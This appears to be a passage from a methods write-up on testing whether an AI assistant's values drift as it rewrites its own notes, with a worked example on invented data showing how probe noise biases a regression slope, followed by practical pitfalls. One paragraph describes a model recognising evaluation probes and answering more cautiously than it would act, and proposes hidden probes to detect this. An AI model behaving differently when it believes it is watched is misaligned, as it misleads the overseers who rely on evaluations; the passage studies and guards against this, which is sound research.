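All the data in this example are invented. Stage 3 is over, and an analyst in a hurry uses only the first of the four readings of each page. She compares runs that started from the same page and regresses their scores after rewrite 10 on their scores after rewrite 5:

| Invented data | First reading only | Four readings, noise removed |
|---|---|---|
| Variance after rewrite 5 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
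| Variance after rewrite 10 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Variance after rewrite 20 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Covariance of rewrites 5 and 10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Slope over five rewrites | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| g per rewrite (90% interval) | 0.92 (0.88 to 0.96) | 0.99 (0.96 to 1.02) |

Using only the first reading, she gets an interval for the slope that lies entirely below 0.98, and she concludes that the assistant's values are contracting. However, repeated readings of the same pages have a variance of 0.09, which is 30% of the variance after rewrite 5. Noise lowers the measured slope by that same 30%, so a true slope of 0.95 would appear as 0.67, the value she found. A noise share of 30% isn't extreme. In *Incorporating measurement error in n = 1 psychological autoregressive modeling*, Schuurman, Houtveen and Hamaker (2015) estimated that noise made up about 30% to 50% of the variance in eight women's daily mood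 ratings.

Biologists have the same problem when they test for *canalization*, the tendency of growing bodies to return to a typical path. *A model of developmental canalization, applied to human cranial form* corrects for it by adding the noise variance back to the covariance between level and later change. In the invented data, this covariance is 0.20 − 0.30 = −0.10, which looks like a pull toward the average. Adding the noise variance of 0.09 leaves −0.01, so nearly all of the apparent pull came from noise in the probes.

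With the noise removed, the interval for g includes 0.98, so the verdict changes from contraction to undecided. The rest of stage 3 can settle it. The corrected variance grows by a factor of 3.8 between rewrites 5 and 20, close to the 4 expected from a random walk and far from the 1.7 expected from contraction at g = 0.92. The gap between the twins goes from 1.10 after the first write to 1.02 after the last. In the main test, the slope is 0.97 (interval 0.91 to 1.03), which puts g between 0.995 and 1.002. Because that range is well inside the margin and the average score hardly changed, the test classifies the assistant's values as following a random walk.

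She would have avoided the mistake by running the main test first, because probe noise has little effect on it.

### What could go wrong in practice?

The provider may update the model halfway through the experiment, so that a different model is reading and writing the same notes. The update could be mistaken for a shift in the trend if all conditions are running at the time, or for an effect of the page limit if the experimenter runs them one after another. The best protection is to run an open-weight model on the experimenter's own machines. Failing that, the experimenter should request a dated version of the model, run all conditions side by side in random order, and probe five frozen pages every week. Four readings of each page take 400 calls and would reveal a shift of about 0.2.

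Measuring tools can change too. Tallam's pilot used an embedding model whose provider doesn't offer dated versions, so the same text might get a different vector a year later. Tallam therefore published the vectors along with the answers.

Shimao and colleagues found with their committees that temperature zero doesn't remove chance on commercial services. This plan doesn't need to remove it, because the replicates measure the resulting noise. The assistants should run at the temperature they would have in real use. Exact reruns are still useful for checking the software, but only on a machine the experimenter controls.

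A model may recognise the probes as a test and answer more cautiously than it would act. If this lowers all scores equally, or shrinks all differences by the same factor, the estimate of g stays correct, because g depends on how the gap between twins changes over time. Recognition that increases during the run can bias the estimate. For example, if later pages are more polished and make the probe sessions look more artificial, the assistant might give the same safe answer whatever its page contains, and the gap would appear to close. The probe cases should therefore have the same format as the day's real work. The experimenter can also hide a few of them among the scripted decisions on the last day. If twins still differ in the hidden cases but not in the open ones, the open probes have stopped measuring the value.

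Some answers will fit none of the four actions, and dropping them can bias the comparison. In Kang and colleagues' study, the judge could not classify 80 answers given after the models came under pressure, and 60 of these came from one of the three models. The plan should specify how to handle such answers. For example, the experimenters could repeat the question once, score the answer as "missing" if it still fits none of the actions, and count the missing answers in each condition.

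The plan avoids judge models for its main score, but the experimenter may still want one to read the pages for signs of haste or caution. A judge from the same family as the assistant may have the same bias toward certain kinds of page, and so miss a change in that direction. Using judges from several families helps, though their agreement isn't proof. In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026), judges from two families both attributed 16 of 36 failures to the agent losing track of a changing fact. Human annotators tended to use that label less, and the judges' agreement on what had caused a failure was barely above chance. A person who doesn't know which run a page came from should therefore score a sample, perhaps 100 pages spread over all five levels and over early and late rewrites. If the judge and the person differ more on late pages than on early ones, the experimenter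 can't use the judge's scores to estimate g.
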